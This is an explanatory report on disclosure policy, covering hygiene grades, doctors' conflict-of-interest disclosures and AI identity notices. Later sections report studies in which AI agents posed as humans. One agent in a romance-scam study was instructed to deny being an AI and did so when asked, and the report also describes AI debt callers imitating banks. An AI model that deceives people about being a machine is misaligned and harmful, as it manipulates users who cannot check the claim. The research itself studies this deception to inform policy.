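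Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, reproduced the hospital result and then showed why it was probably wrong. Jin and Leslie had compared Los Angeles with the rest of California between 1995 and 1999. Using data from earlier years, Ho and colleagues found that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had hit Southern California just before that period. It seems to have come mainly from a single large egg ranch. Illness then fell across the region as the outbreak ended and egg producers adopted stricter safety measures. In 1998, reported salmonella fell by about 20% in Los Angeles and about 41% in neighbouring Orange County, which had no restaurant grades.

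Ho and colleagues also ran the original analysis on the other Southern California counties as if they had introduced grades in 1998, which none had, and found almost the same "effect" there. The statistical model also wrongly used a single trend for food-related illness and other digestive disorders outside Los Angeles, when one was falling and the other was rising. Correcting this reduced the estimated effect of mandatory grades by about a third over the original period. When Ho and colleagues also compared Los Angeles with its Southern California neighbours, no effect remained.

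In a reply under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintain that admissions fell relative to central and northern California. They accept that there was no significant difference from the rest of Southern California, and suggest that the grades may have improved hygiene beyond the county. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, find this implausible. Los Angeles had more than 20,000 restaurants to inspect, so any benefit should have appeared there first and spread gradually, but illness fell at the same time across more than 55,000 square miles. Northern California is also a poor comparison because the outbreak did not reach it.

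This explanation is much more convincing than the spillover explanation, but the reanalysis does not prove that grades had no effect on health. Over the longer period from 1993 to 2009, the corrected estimate is that mandatory grades increased admissions by about 3%. Its standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from a 14% decrease to a 23% increase. This is evidence against the 20% decline, but a smaller decline remains possible.

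Nobody re-examined the illness result for nearly 15 years. By the time of the reanalysis, nearly 30 jurisdictions worldwide had adopted restaurant grades, and Ho and colleagues found that officials or commentators had cited the result in 61% of the debates they identified. Fung and colleagues had made the Los Angeles grades their model of good disclosure, and even Ben-Shahar and Schneider had once treated them as an example of successful simplification.

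Ho and colleagues did not test the findings on scores and revenue, so those still stand. But without the fall in illness, it is harder to tell whether scores rose because kitchens became cleaner or because inspectors became more lenient. The Transparency Policy Project, which continues the work of Fung and colleagues, acknowledges some evidence that inspectors became more lenient over time and reports that Ho found grade inflation in San Diego.

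A later project in San Francisco gives some support to both routes. For *Digitizing Disclosure*, researchers worked with the city and the review site Yelp to put hygiene scores on restaurants' pages. Purchase intentions for restaurants with low scores fell by 12% relative to those with higher scores. When they added an alert to the low scorers' pages, intentions fell by a further 9%. Restaurants that had received an alert were less likely to receive a second one, which suggests that some improved.

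### Five conditions for an effect

Taken together, these cases suggest that a disclosure is most likely to change something when it meets five conditions:

1. The fact is new to the person who receives it. Los Angeles had inspected its restaurants for years, but their revenue did not vary with their scores until the grades went up in the windows.
2. People notice it. Almost no one opens a software licence, whereas a Yelp user can hardly miss an alert.
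3. People can easily compare it with something. The dollar total on a payday envelope uses the same unit as the borrower's wages and bills.
4. It arrives when people can still act on it. Diners see a grade before they walk in. The payday envelope came too late for the loan inside it but in time for the decision to renew.
5. An unfavourable disclosure costs the seller something, and the seller can avoid that cost by improving the product. Manufacturers could remove trans fat and then advertise the fact.

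The evidence is strongest for noticing and comparison, because the Yelp and payday experiments changed how people received the information while the business stayed the same. The other conditions come from comparing cases that differ in many ways, so they are a reasonable checklist but not a tested theory. Calorie labels meet most of the conditions and still have a very small effect on buyers.

Users of some products learn something new from a notice that they are talking to an AI, but someone who has just downloaded an app with "AI companion" in its name already knows.

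Getting users to notice the disclosure should be the easiest condition to meet, at least at first. They are far more likely to notice a short sentence above the text box or at the start of a call than a term in a licence agreement. But the conversation that follows also competes for their attention, and the European Commission expects people to stop noticing messages they see often. A company can also comply with the rule while giving its chatbot a human name, a photograph and a sympathetic manner, much as a lender can surround an interest rate with cheerful advertising.

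A more serious problem is that an identity notice doesn't help users choose between chatbots. A restaurant grade helps diners choose between two restaurants, but the notice is the same on every chatbot, so it only allows a comparison between an AI and a human. Even that comparison may mislead users, since customers in the mortgage experiment turned against brokers when the disclosure drew attention to brokers' pay. If a chatbot must disclose what it is but a poorly trained human adviser need not disclose anything, some users may choose the adviser even when the chatbot is the better source.

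The notice arrives before the first reply, which is early enough for someone who would prefer to speak to a person, but it helps only if a person is available. A customer whose bank has closed its telephone line learns that she is talking to software and has to carry on. Users make other decisions much later. A chatbot may recommend an investment 40 messages into a conversation, when the notice has long since scrolled off the screen.

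Identity notices seem least effective at changing what sellers do. A manufacturer that removes trans fat can print a lower figure on the label, but a company that halves its chatbot's error rate must display the same sentence as before. The notice gives the company no new reason to make the chatbot more accurate, more honest or safer, because it wouldn't show any of these improvements.

If callers hang up when they hear the required notice that they are talking to an AI, a company could hire more people, offer an easy transfer to a human, or stop using bots for the calls that customers care about most. It could also make its chatbot warmer so that users stay despite the notice. Businesses that profit from passing a bot off as a person would lose that advantage. Reducing this deception would be a real achievement, but it would not bring users' trust in a bot closer to the bot's reliability.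 A companion app whose customers came for an AI probably loses no business because of the notice, so its seller has little reason to respond.

In some markets, sellers have a reason to disclose good news even when no law requires it. A restaurant with an A wants to display it, and diners may then suspect the restaurants that display nothing. Jin and Leslie found only small differences between places where grades were mandatory and places where they were voluntary, although they caution that restaurants may have expected a mandate soon. A company with human staff could likewise advertise that customers will reach a real person. But the county issued the restaurant grades, whereas a caller has no simple way to check a company's claim that its agent is human. True claims are worth little unless someone punishes false ones, which is a better argument for a legal rule about identity than any of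 the evidence on calorie disclosure.

### Where the comparison is weak

Most consumer disclosures are meant to change what people buy, whereas an identity notice is meant to change how they interpret everything the chatbot writes afterwards. Users might keep the same chatbot and ask it the same questions but treat the answers more carefully, which would not show up in sales figures. Labels on sponsored content are a closer comparison because they also concern how to read a message. Disclosure in medicine is closer too, because patients receive advice they often cannot check.

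The critics' case also applies only partly to AI disclosure, because much of their evidence concerns long or complicated documents, and "You are interacting with an AI system" is short and simple. But users still need an accurate idea of what that sentence implies about the system. A calorie label is easier to interpret because a kilocalorie means the same thing every year. AI systems change quickly, while the wording of the disclosure doesn't. A user who last tried a chatbot in 2023 may read it as a warning about invented facts and clumsy arithmetic, and so distrust answers that a current system gets right. Another user may have heard that AI now proves famous theorems and conclude that it must also be right about her tenancy agreement.

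Unlike a menu that lists calories, a chatbot can also discuss its own label. If a user remarks that she is only talking to a machine, it may give a thoughtful and affectionate reply that makes the label seem less important. She will get most of her evidence about how much the label should count from the chatbot it describes.

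## When medical disclosure changes what patients and doctors do

The closest medical parallel to a notice about who is advising you is the disclosure of a conflict of interest, where an adviser's personal gain is at odds with professional duty. For example, a doctor might prescribe a drug whose maker pays her to give talks. Disclosing the payments should let her patient judge how cautiously to treat the advice. In practice, disclosure has sometimes changed the adviser's behavior, sometimes the patient's, and sometimes neither. Some of the largest changes left the person receiving the advice worse off.

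### Advisers, estimators and jars of coins

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) provides the best-known evidence that disclosure can backfire. Cain's dissertation of the same name describes the experiment in detail. Some of the 147 Carnegie Mellon University students who took part were estimators, who guessed the value of the coins in six jars after seeing each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away. The others were advisers, who could examine each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Estimators read an adviser's written suggestion before guessing.

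Estimators could earn $5 for a guess within 50 cents of the true value, and less the further off they were. In one group, advisers were paid on the same scale, so both sides wanted an accurate guess. In the other two groups, advisers earned more if the estimator guessed too high, up to $5.50 for a guess more than $5 above the true value. Estimators in only one of these two groups were told about the conflict. They read, in large bold type under the suggestion, that the adviser's pay depended on how high their estimate was.

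| Average per jar | Shared interest | Conflict, not disclosed | Conflict, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Gap between suggestion and guess | $3.61 | $5.17 | $7.64 |
| Size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

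Disclosure raised the advisers' suggestions by $4.00. Estimators who saw the note moved only about $2.50 further from the suggestion, which was too little to offset the extra exaggeration. Their individual guesses were further from the truth than guesses made without disclosure, but the errors cancelled out in the average, which was $18.14 when the jars held an average of $18.16.

The increases in exaggeration and error were statistically significant, but the extra discounting was not, and the estimators' loss of earnings was borderline (*p* = 0.052). Cain also acknowledges a flaw in the task. Advisers with no reason to exaggerate underestimated the jars' value by about $2.50, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth, and an estimator who sensibly discounted it could end up with a worse guess.

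A second experiment avoided this problem by asking 261 people about the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. Each estimator kept the same adviser for four rounds, and advisers had to write the disclosure by hand. On average, advisers without a conflict suggested about $204,000, those with an undisclosed conflict $236,000, and those with a disclosed conflict $255,000. This time estimators discounted the advice significantly, which tended to make their guesses more accurate. But Cain reports that disclosure affected earnings in much the same way as before.

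Cain offers two reasons why advisers exaggerate more after disclosure. The first is strategic, because an adviser who expects the listener to discount the advice raises the figure to compensate. The second is moral licensing, in which advisers feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examined both mechanisms in later experiments.

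Estimators have a harder problem, because they learn from the note that the advice may be too high but not by how much. People also find it difficult to ignore a number they have seen. In another experiment that Cain describes, 112 students answered questions, such as how many people live in the United States, after seeing a figure 50% too high or too low. Some also read a warning that the figure came from someone who wanted them to answer too high, or too low. The figures strongly affected their answers, and the warnings made no significant difference.

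Other laboratory experiments have found that disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that these experiments often make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Real advisers with a conflict usually believe what they say, and a patient can't easily correct for a bias the doctor doesn't know she has. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, used coin jars to study advisers with reputations to protect, and suggest that competition for clients may make mandatory disclosure unnecessary.

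### Why people follow advice they distrust

In the coin experiment, estimators at least adjusted in the right direction. But in *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that disclosure can make people more likely to follow advice even though they trust it less.

In their first experiment, members of the public in Pittsburgh worked in pairs of strangers, a chooser and an adviser. The chooser had to pick one of two lotteries, each decided by a die roll. The best prize in lottery A was a $20 Amazon voucher, while the same roll in lottery B won a Milky Way bar. In a pre-test, 98% of people preferred A. The adviser recommended a lottery in writing and then watched the chooser decide. Advisers with a conflict of interest got a roll of their own only if the chooser picked B. Some had to disclose this in a written statement ending "so it is in my interest that you choose die B".

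Choosers could see all the prizes, so they didn't need the adviser's expertise. Yet disclosure raised the share who took the worse lottery from 42% to 76%. Among choosers whose adviser had recommended B, disclosure lowered trust from 3.35 to 2.86 on a five-point scale. They also felt more pressure to help the adviser, were more uncomfortable refusing, and were less pleased with their choice.

Sah and colleagues call this the panhandler effect, after the way people give to a beggar whom they would have crossed the street to avoid. The adviser's statement was supposed to be a warning, but choosers heard it as a request for a favour. Later experiments varied who disclosed the conflict and who saw the decision:

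| Experiment | Situation | Choosers who took the worse lottery |
|---|---|---|
| First (120 pairs) | Adviser has no conflict | 7% |
| | Adviser has a conflict but does not disclose it | 42% |
| | Adviser discloses the conflict | 76% |
| Fourth (126 pairs) | Researchers disclose it and the adviser does not know | 43% |
| | Researchers disclose it and the adviser knows | 60% |
| | Adviser discloses it | 77% |
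| Fifth (139 pairs) | Private decision, no disclosure | 12% |
| | Private decision after disclosure | 42% |
| | Decision in front of the adviser after disclosure | 71% |
| | The same choosers, once the adviser has left | 41% |

In the fourth experiment, all three groups of choosers had the same information and trusted the advice about equally, but they differed in whether the adviser could read anything into a refusal. Choosers helped the adviser less often when the adviser didn't know that they knew about the conflict of interest, which suggests that generosity doesn't explain the result. Privacy and a chance to reconsider also reduced compliance, but people who decided alone were still much more likely to take the worse lottery if the adviser had disclosed the conflict.

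The prizes were small, so choosers gave up little to avoid an awkward moment, but raising the top prize to $50 did not weaken the effect. In that experiment, 30% of choosers took the worse lottery without disclosure and 75% with it. A patient deciding about surgery has far more to lose, but also has a longer relationship with the adviser and is much less able to judge the options alone.

Patients may also worry that rejecting a doctor's advice after he discloses a conflict of interest will look like an accusation of bias. For example, a patient who turns down a drug because she dislikes tablets may seem to be calling him corrupt. In *Insinuation Anxiety* (2018), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain report this fear among people whose advisers had disclosed a conflict, based on three experiments with medical scenarios and a field experiment with money at stake.

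### Letters to patients and a public database

Disclosure had much less effect on actual patients. In *Patient responses to physician disclosures of industry conflicts of interest*, Rose, Sah and colleagues (2021) ran a randomised trial at the Cleveland Clinic with 1,903 patients whose doctors had earned more than $20,000 from industry in the past year. Some patients received an ordinary appointment reminder, and others received one that disclosed the doctor's financial ties. Some versions of the disclosure also explained the risks or benefits of such ties.

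Patients who received the disclosure letter missed or cancelled their appointments about as often as those who didn't. Of the 1,276 patients eligible for a survey after their visit, 867 completed it. Those who had received the letter knew more about their doctor's finances, but Rose and colleagues found no significant difference in trust in the doctor or the hospital.

The letter reached patients at home, before they met the doctor, so it avoided much of the face-to-face pressure in the lottery experiments. Rose and colleagues measured attendance, knowledge and trust, but not whether patients accepted the treatment their doctor recommended. Their results are therefore consistent with the finding that people may follow advice they distrust. But they suggest that disclosure may not reduce trust in the first place when people already know the adviser and have chosen to see her.

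A much larger disclosure began in 2014, when the US government published Open Payments, a database of what drug and device companies pay individual doctors. The Physician Payments Sunshine Act of 2010 requires companies to report these payments. *US Nationwide Disclosure of Industry Payments and Public Trust in Physicians* (Kanter, Carpenter and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 1,388 adults who kept the same doctor, just before the database was published and again two years later. It compared people in most of the country with those in Massachusetts, Minnesota and Vermont, where state laws had already made payments public.

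Relative to those three states, trust in one's own doctor fell by 0.56 points on a scale from 5 to 25, starting from an average of 20.5. Trust in the medical profession fell by 0.35 points. Both changes are small. The first is an effect size of roughly 0.16, based on the standard errors that Kanter and colleagues report. A survey the size of the Cleveland one, with patients divided among several versions of a letter, could easily be too small to detect it. The comparison also includes only 144 people from the three states, so anything else that changed trust there between 2014 and 2016 could have distorted the result.

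Only about 3% of respondents knew whether their own doctor had received payments, so those payments can hardly explain the loss of trust. Kanter and colleagues suspect the cause was news coverage, which focused on the few doctors who received very large sums. The median annual payment in 2015 was $201. If they are right, patients came to trust their doctors less whether or not those doctors took any money, so their trust changed without becoming more accurate.

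### Doctors who changed before anyone could look

Evidence on prescribing is more encouraging for supporters of disclosure. Massachusetts introduced its own disclosure law in 2009. In *Regulating Conflicts of Interest in Medicine Through Public Disclosure*, Chao and Larkin compared prescriptions by 5,730 doctors there and in four other states over 48 months. After the law, Massachusetts doctors prescribed fewer brand-name drugs relative to doctors in the other states, and the change came mostly from those who had previously prescribed the most.

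The fall began before the state released any payment data, so patients and hospital managers cannot have caused it by reading the data. Chao and Larkin think some doctors changed their behaviour to avoid appearing biased.

*Impact of the Affordable Care Act's Physician Payments Sunshine Act*, by Li, Wu and colleagues, found a similar pattern after the national law. The study covered 1,249 doctors near the borders between states with and without an earlier disclosure law. New prescriptions of branded statins, which lower cholesterol, fell by 7%, while generic prescriptions barely changed. The fall was 15% among the third of doctors whose patients had previously had the highest drug spending. Again, the decline was clearest after companies had to start recording payments but before anyone could look them up. The absolute change was small, since doctors in the affected states wrote only about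 0.4 new branded statin prescriptions a month for patients of the three insurers in the data.

Guo, Sriram and Manchanda (2020), in *Let the Sunshine In*, also compared doctors on either side of the Massachusetts border and found fewer prescriptions of statins, antidepressants and antipsychotics. According to *From symbolism to substance*, an article on the state laws, both branded and generic prescriptions fell in that study. This could mean that some patients went without a drug they needed, whereas switching from a brand to an equivalent generic saves money without harming the patient. The same article reports negligible effects in Maine and West Virginia, and evidence that banning gifts reduced the spread of new drugs more than disclosure alone did.

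Researchers also disagree about which doctors responded. In Chao and Larkin's analysis of about 2,700 doctors at Massachusetts academic medical centres, described in UCLA Anderson Review, those who accepted the most money showed no significant change. That would mean disclosure had the least effect on the doctors with the biggest conflicts. Heavy prescribers could still have responded strongly, because some doctors prescribe expensive drugs without taking much money.

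Companies seem to have adjusted too. Cheng, Duan and Zhou (2024), in *Assessing the impact of the Physician Payments Sunshine Act*, followed four large drug companies and found that they bought meals for fewer doctors after the national law, while their spending on travel showed no clear change. *Impact of US industry payment disclosure laws on payments to surgeons* found that orthopaedic surgeons received more payments after disclosure, mostly for food and drink, but that the median payment was smaller. Many small payments look better in a public database than a few large ones, which may explain the change. The payments haven't stopped, and Catherman, in *Pharma companies paid providers $14.7 billion in 2025*, notes that companies can also fund nonprofits whose payments to doctors need no reporting.

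The most recent national test found a very small effect. In 2021 the Sunshine Act expanded to cover nurse practitioners, physician assistants and similar staff who prescribe drugs. Nadeem, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sunshine Act expansion and the prescription of generic medications*, compared about 440,000 of them with about 812,000 doctors whom the change did not affect. The generic share of their prescriptions rose by 0.23 percentage points relative to the doctors' share. The large sample makes this estimate precise (95% confidence interval 0.19 to 0.27), but the increase is only about one prescription in 430, which the researchers call likely clinically insignificant.

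This group already prescribed generics about 85% of the time and received smaller payments than doctors, so there was less room for disclosure to change their prescribing. Nadeem and colleagues looked only at the average, and heavy prescribers may have changed more. Even so, the 7% fall in branded statins seems to be a result for one class of drugs in one region rather than a general estimate of disclosure's effect.

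### The warning on antidepressants

In 2004 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required antidepressants to carry a boxed warning, its most serious kind, about suicidal thoughts and behaviour in people under 18. The agency's analysis of short trials had found a relative risk of 1.95 (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 2.98), according to *Antidepressant Prescribing and Suicide/Self-Harm by Young Australians*. If two in 100 young people on a placebo had such thoughts or behaviour, about four in 100 on the drug would. In 2007 the FDA extended the warning to adults under 25.

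The FDA's antidepressant warning tells people about a specific danger of a specific drug while they can still choose something else. *The FDA "Black Box" Warning on Antidepressant Suicide Risk in Young Adults* reports that prescriptions declined afterwards, and argues that the warning may have done more harm than good by leaving people with severe depression untreated. One much-cited study linked a 22% fall in prescriptions of the most common type of antidepressant to a rise in youth suicide. A fall that large would far exceed any effect of the payment laws.

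Researchers still dispute whether care got worse. *Duty to Warn* (Spielmans, Spence-Sing and Parry, 2020) reviewed the research on harm from the warning and concluded that the evidence for the original risk justifies the warning. It also rejects a study that claimed to find no increased risk from one of the drugs, because that study's measure of suicidality was probably invalid. The Australian paper calls the link between fewer prescriptions and more suicides incorrect.

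Much of the case for harm rests on comparisons of national trends in prescriptions and suicides. These comparisons cannot show whether the young people who died had gone without medication, or whether something else raised the suicide rate in the same years. There are also reports of individual patients who refused treatment and got worse, including two in the paper critical of the warning, but nobody knows how those patients would have fared on the drug. Goodman and Storch (2020), in a commentary on *Duty to Warn*, support the review but note that its conclusions also rest mostly on correlations. Goodman chaired the FDA committee whose hearings led to the warning.

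No one has therefore proven either that the warning caused extra suicides or that it did no harm. A fall in prescriptions alone can't settle the question, because its effect depends on who stopped getting the drug. The fall would be an improvement if these were teenagers with mild depression who had better options, but a serious loss if the drug would have kept them alive.

### Understanding a consent form

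Doctors and researchers must also obtain informed consent, which means explaining a treatment or study and its risks before a person agrees to it. In a 2004 review of 42 trials with research volunteers, James Flory and Ezekiel Emanuel found that most videos and other multimedia, and most redesigned consent forms, did not clearly improve understanding. Spending more time talking with each person seemed to work best.

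A patient who remembers a consent form may still misunderstand it. She can repeat that a trial is "randomised" without realising that chance, not her doctor, will decide which treatment she gets. Users can likewise remember a one-line AI notice without understanding what it means.

### How far the medical evidence applies to chatbots

Unlike a doctor's statement about payments, an identity notice reveals no financial interest, so it has no obvious way to trigger the panhandler effect, in which disclosure feels like a request for a favour. An intent notice is closer to the doctor's statement because it states who gains if the user follows the advice. But a user can close a chatbot in private, and the lottery experiments suggest that this would relieve much of the pressure to comply. The remaining pressure depends on whether people feel awkward about refusing a machine at all.

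The advisers' reaction may carry over to chatbots more easily. If a notice makes customers more sceptical and sales fall, a company can instruct its chatbot to argue harder, much as the advisers in the coin experiment raised their suggestions. Its staff may also feel more comfortable doing so because the notice has warned customers. The medical studies did not test this analogy, but if it holds, an experiment with a fixed chatbot script could overstate how much a notice protects people once companies have had time to respond.

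Doctors, by contrast, seem to have improved because disclosure threatened to embarrass them individually, and they could avoid this by declining a payment or prescribing a generic. An identity notice is the same for every chatbot, so a company can't avoid embarrassment by changing its own behavior. Users may react to the notice more as the public did to Open Payments, losing trust in all chatbots after news stories about a few that gave dangerous advice.

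## When people do not know they are dealing with a machine

The first premise assumes that, without a notice, users would mistake a machine for a person. Whether they would depends mostly on the medium and on how the operator has set up the machine.

### How often machines pass as human

In the standard Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, an interrogator exchanges text messages with a person and a machine at the same time and then decides which is the person. A machine passes if interrogators do no better than chance. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) ran 1,023 of these games with 284 students and online workers. Some models received only an instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others also received the persona of an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture.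 Games lasted up to five minutes, and in a later replication 205 people had to keep talking for 15 minutes.

| Machine | Persona | Chosen as the human after 5 minutes | After 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 73% | Not tested |
| GPT-5 | Yes | Not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Yes | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | No | 38% | Not tested |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 36% | Not tested |
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | No | 23% | 17% |
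| GPT-4o | No | 21% | Not tested |

The interrogators knew that one of the two was a machine, and they were trying to identify it. A customer typing to a helpdesk usually isn't, so machines may well pass as human more often in ordinary life. However, GPT-4.5 passed only when given the persona, and Jones and Bergen note that a model without any instructions might have admitted to being an AI. So when someone mistakes a current chatbot for a person, an operator has probably set it up to seem human.

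Neither knowledge of language models nor frequent chatbot use consistently predicted how well people could tell a machine from a human. The most accurate interrogators typed nonsense or told the other party to ignore its previous instructions, which few people would do when talking to someone from their bank.

*Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier game in which over 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a bot. When the partner was a bot, players recognised it 60% of the time. Wellyanto and colleagues ran a harder test, in which an AI used ten years of one researcher's private messages to impersonate that researcher to friends and colleagues. Friends preferred the AI to another friend's impersonation in 7 rounds of 10, and picked the real researcher over the AI in 13 of 20. Neither result differs reliably from guessing, and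 with so few rounds only a very large difference would have shown up.

Speech has been harder to fake than text, but that may no longer be true. *Human or Machine?* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,968 judgements of short recorded conversations. Listeners judged the nine voice systems to be human between 7% and 31% of the time, whereas they recognised real people in 87% of the English recordings and 70% of the Chinese ones. But in *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), which used 16 excerpts from simulated scam calls, listeners did worse than chance at telling AI voices from human ones.

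The two results are compatible if a voice is easier to imitate than a conversation. An excerpt only has to sound right, while a live system must also pause, react and show feeling at the right moments. Li and colleagues found some evidence for this, as speech they synthesised from a written script fooled listeners more often than most of the conversational systems did. Passing as human is therefore easier for a caller that mainly reads out a script. The judgements date from September 2025 or earlier and concern models such as GPT-4o, so they probably understate what voice systems can do now.

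Most people can still tell when they are talking to an AI on live video. In *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset* (2026), 80.5% of people who had talked to a video agent reported realising within ten seconds that it was an AI, mostly from its movements, face and voice. Only 1% said they never realised. These figures rely on people's memories, and the question itself revealed that they had been talking to an AI.

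### A week with a partner who was not there

All of these tests are short, and most ask people to look for a machine. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) studied people who had no reason to look for one. The paper investigated romance-baiting, a fraud in which criminals befriend or court someone by text for weeks, then steer them into a fake investment.

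Twenty-two volunteers agreed to take part in a study of how people form relationships online. Each chatted with two partners on WhatsApp for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. The researchers told the volunteers both partners were people, but one was an AI agent that delayed its replies, made typing errors, went offline at night and had instructions to deny being an AI. Both partners followed an agenda taken from scammers' playbooks, though they kept the conversation platonic. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

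Volunteers trusted the AI partner more than the human partner and sent it most of their messages. They installed the AI partner's app 46% of the time, compared with 18% for the human partner's. A few had doubts. One asked the AI partner whether AI was writing its answers, and believed it when it said it was typing between work projects. After the researchers revealed that the partner was an AI, the volunteer wrote, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real."

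The gap in compliance is weak evidence that AI is better than people at running scams. In a group of 22, those percentages come to about ten people against four. The human partners had six hours of training, whereas real scammers have months of practice, and the AI and human partners recommended different apps. Ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out. The experiment is better evidence that an AI can keep up the pretence for a week, because that finding does not depend on how skilled the human partners were.

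Once the volunteers learned that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 correctly said which. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, since people reinterpret oddities they had earlier explained away. That is plausible, but guessing would have produced about 11 correct answers, so the volunteers must already have had real clues. They had not put them together because nobody had given them a reason to ask whether a partner was an AI. This is the strongest argument for a notice in this research, because telling people the truth let them use evidence they already had.

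### Which settings leave people unaware

The volunteers were unaware because they thought they were in a place for meeting people. Dating apps and social media create the same expectation, and they connect strangers through text, where machines most easily pass as human. Jones told UC San Diego that people who meet strangers online should be "much less confident that they know they're talking to a human". Online games are similar. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) describes an AI called Cicero that played 40 anonymous games of Diplomacy, in which players negotiate alliances and betray each other, against 82 people. No message in any game showed that a player had identified it as a machine, although some may have wondered without saying so.

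People also tend to assume that a phone call comes from a person, particularly if the caller seems to know something about them. Sixth Tone's *Authorities Target Loan Agencies Over AI-Driven Phone Harassment* describes Chinese loan agencies that bought names, workplaces and home addresses and fed them to AI callers, which imitated well-known banks in response to certain words. Expectations are more mixed in customer service. Many people who open a chat window on a shop's website expect a bot, but the window often looks the same whether a bot or a person is typing. By contrast, people who open a chatbot app already know they will be talking to a machine.

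People are most thoroughly deceived about whether they are dealing with a machine when it poses as a dating partner or a scam caller, and the operators behind these are the least likely to obey a disclosure law. The law would not always apply to them either. All 34 scam insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, but human workers still ran the conversations and pasted in the text. The European rule does not cover that arrangement. Legal notices can do more on sales calls, on helpdesks and wherever else a respectable company has not told customers whether they are dealing with a machine.

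### A sales call with and without the notice

In the best-known test of telling people they are dealing with a machine, *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive a sales call from either a chatbot or a human worker. They were customers of a financial services company, according to *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*, a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS. The calls were highly structured, so the bot rarely had to improvise.

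When customers did not know they were talking to a bot, it sold as much as proficient staff and four times as much as inexperienced staff. When it identified itself before the conversation, purchases fell by more than 79.7%, a drop that hang-ups do not explain. Calls also became much shorter. Customers who heard the disclosure were curt with the bot and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic than other customers did.

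An effect this large shows that an identity notice can change behaviour, as the second and third premises require, but not that it helps customers choose better. Luo and colleagues treat the reaction as prejudice because the bot was as competent as good staff, but its competence was in selling. A customer who refuses a financial product because a machine is offering it may lose something useful or avoid something she would have regretted, and sales figures are not enough to tell which happened.

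The bot's success may also be limited to scripted sales. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied calls asking people to repay overdue loans and found AI callers much less effective than humans. Handing borrowers over to a human after six days closed much of the gap. But a year later, borrowers whom the AI had called first had still repaid 1% less of the original late payment than those who had dealt only with humans, and they were more likely to miss later payments. The researchers suspect that people feel less bound by a promise made to an AI.

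### Cooperating with a partner labelled as a bot

Economic games are further from daily life, but they show the effect of the label itself more clearly. In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (2019), Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players choose whether to cooperate. Each player earns more by refusing, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both refuse.

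Half the participants played with a person and half with a bot that rewarded cooperation, forgave occasional lapses and punished long refusals. The researchers told about half of each group the truth about their partner and misled the rest. Some people therefore played with a human they believed was a bot. If they cooperated less than people who were correctly told their partner was human, only the label could explain the difference.

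People cooperated less when told their partner was a bot. Bots brought out slightly more cooperation than humans (46% against 41%), but the bot label lowered cooperation by about ten percentage points, which erased that advantage. The label made no detectable difference in the first round, but by the second it did, whether or not the partner had just cooperated. The gap had not closed after 50 rounds.

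The bots also adjusted. Their algorithm estimated the payoff it could get, and it made fewer attempts to reach mutual cooperation as that estimate fell. The estimate became lower with people who knew they were playing a bot. So the label made people less cooperative, which in turn made the bot a somewhat worse partner. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues tried to offset this by adding a sentence that told another 190 people that players do better if they treat the bot as if it were human. Those people behaved much like the others who knew they were playing a bot.

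Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) ran a larger experiment with ChatGPT, reported in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*. In five games, 2,905 people made decisions knowing that they would face either another participant or ChatGPT acting on that participant's behalf. The other participant received the money in both cases.

| Game and decision | Facing a human | Facing ChatGPT | How ChatGPT played |
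|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game: send money that triples on the way | 74% | 62% | Often trusted others, but returned little |
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperate | 56% | 49% | Always cooperated |
| Stag hunt: cooperate | 76% | 70% | Always cooperated |
| Coordination game: pick the most popular of five planets | 69% | 60% | Rarely picked the most popular |
| Ultimatum game: average offer out of 10 | 4.81 | 4.53 | Accepted lower offers than people did |

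The last column shows whether the lower trust was deserved, as the fourth premise requires. Participants trusted the AI less in every game. In the trust game, their wariness was justified because ChatGPT returned little. In the stag hunt, cooperating with a partner who also cooperates earns 8 units and refusing earns 5, so people who refused because they faced ChatGPT earned less. Participants had no feedback between games and could not have known in which ones their wariness was justified.

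In one version of the experiment, participants knew that the other player might have delegated the decision to ChatGPT, but not whether this had happened. They expected delegation to be common, and players did delegate 41% of their decisions. Yet in every game, participants behaved as they did towards a human. This supports the Commission's refusal to treat general awareness of chatbots as a substitute for a notice.

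### What may have dated

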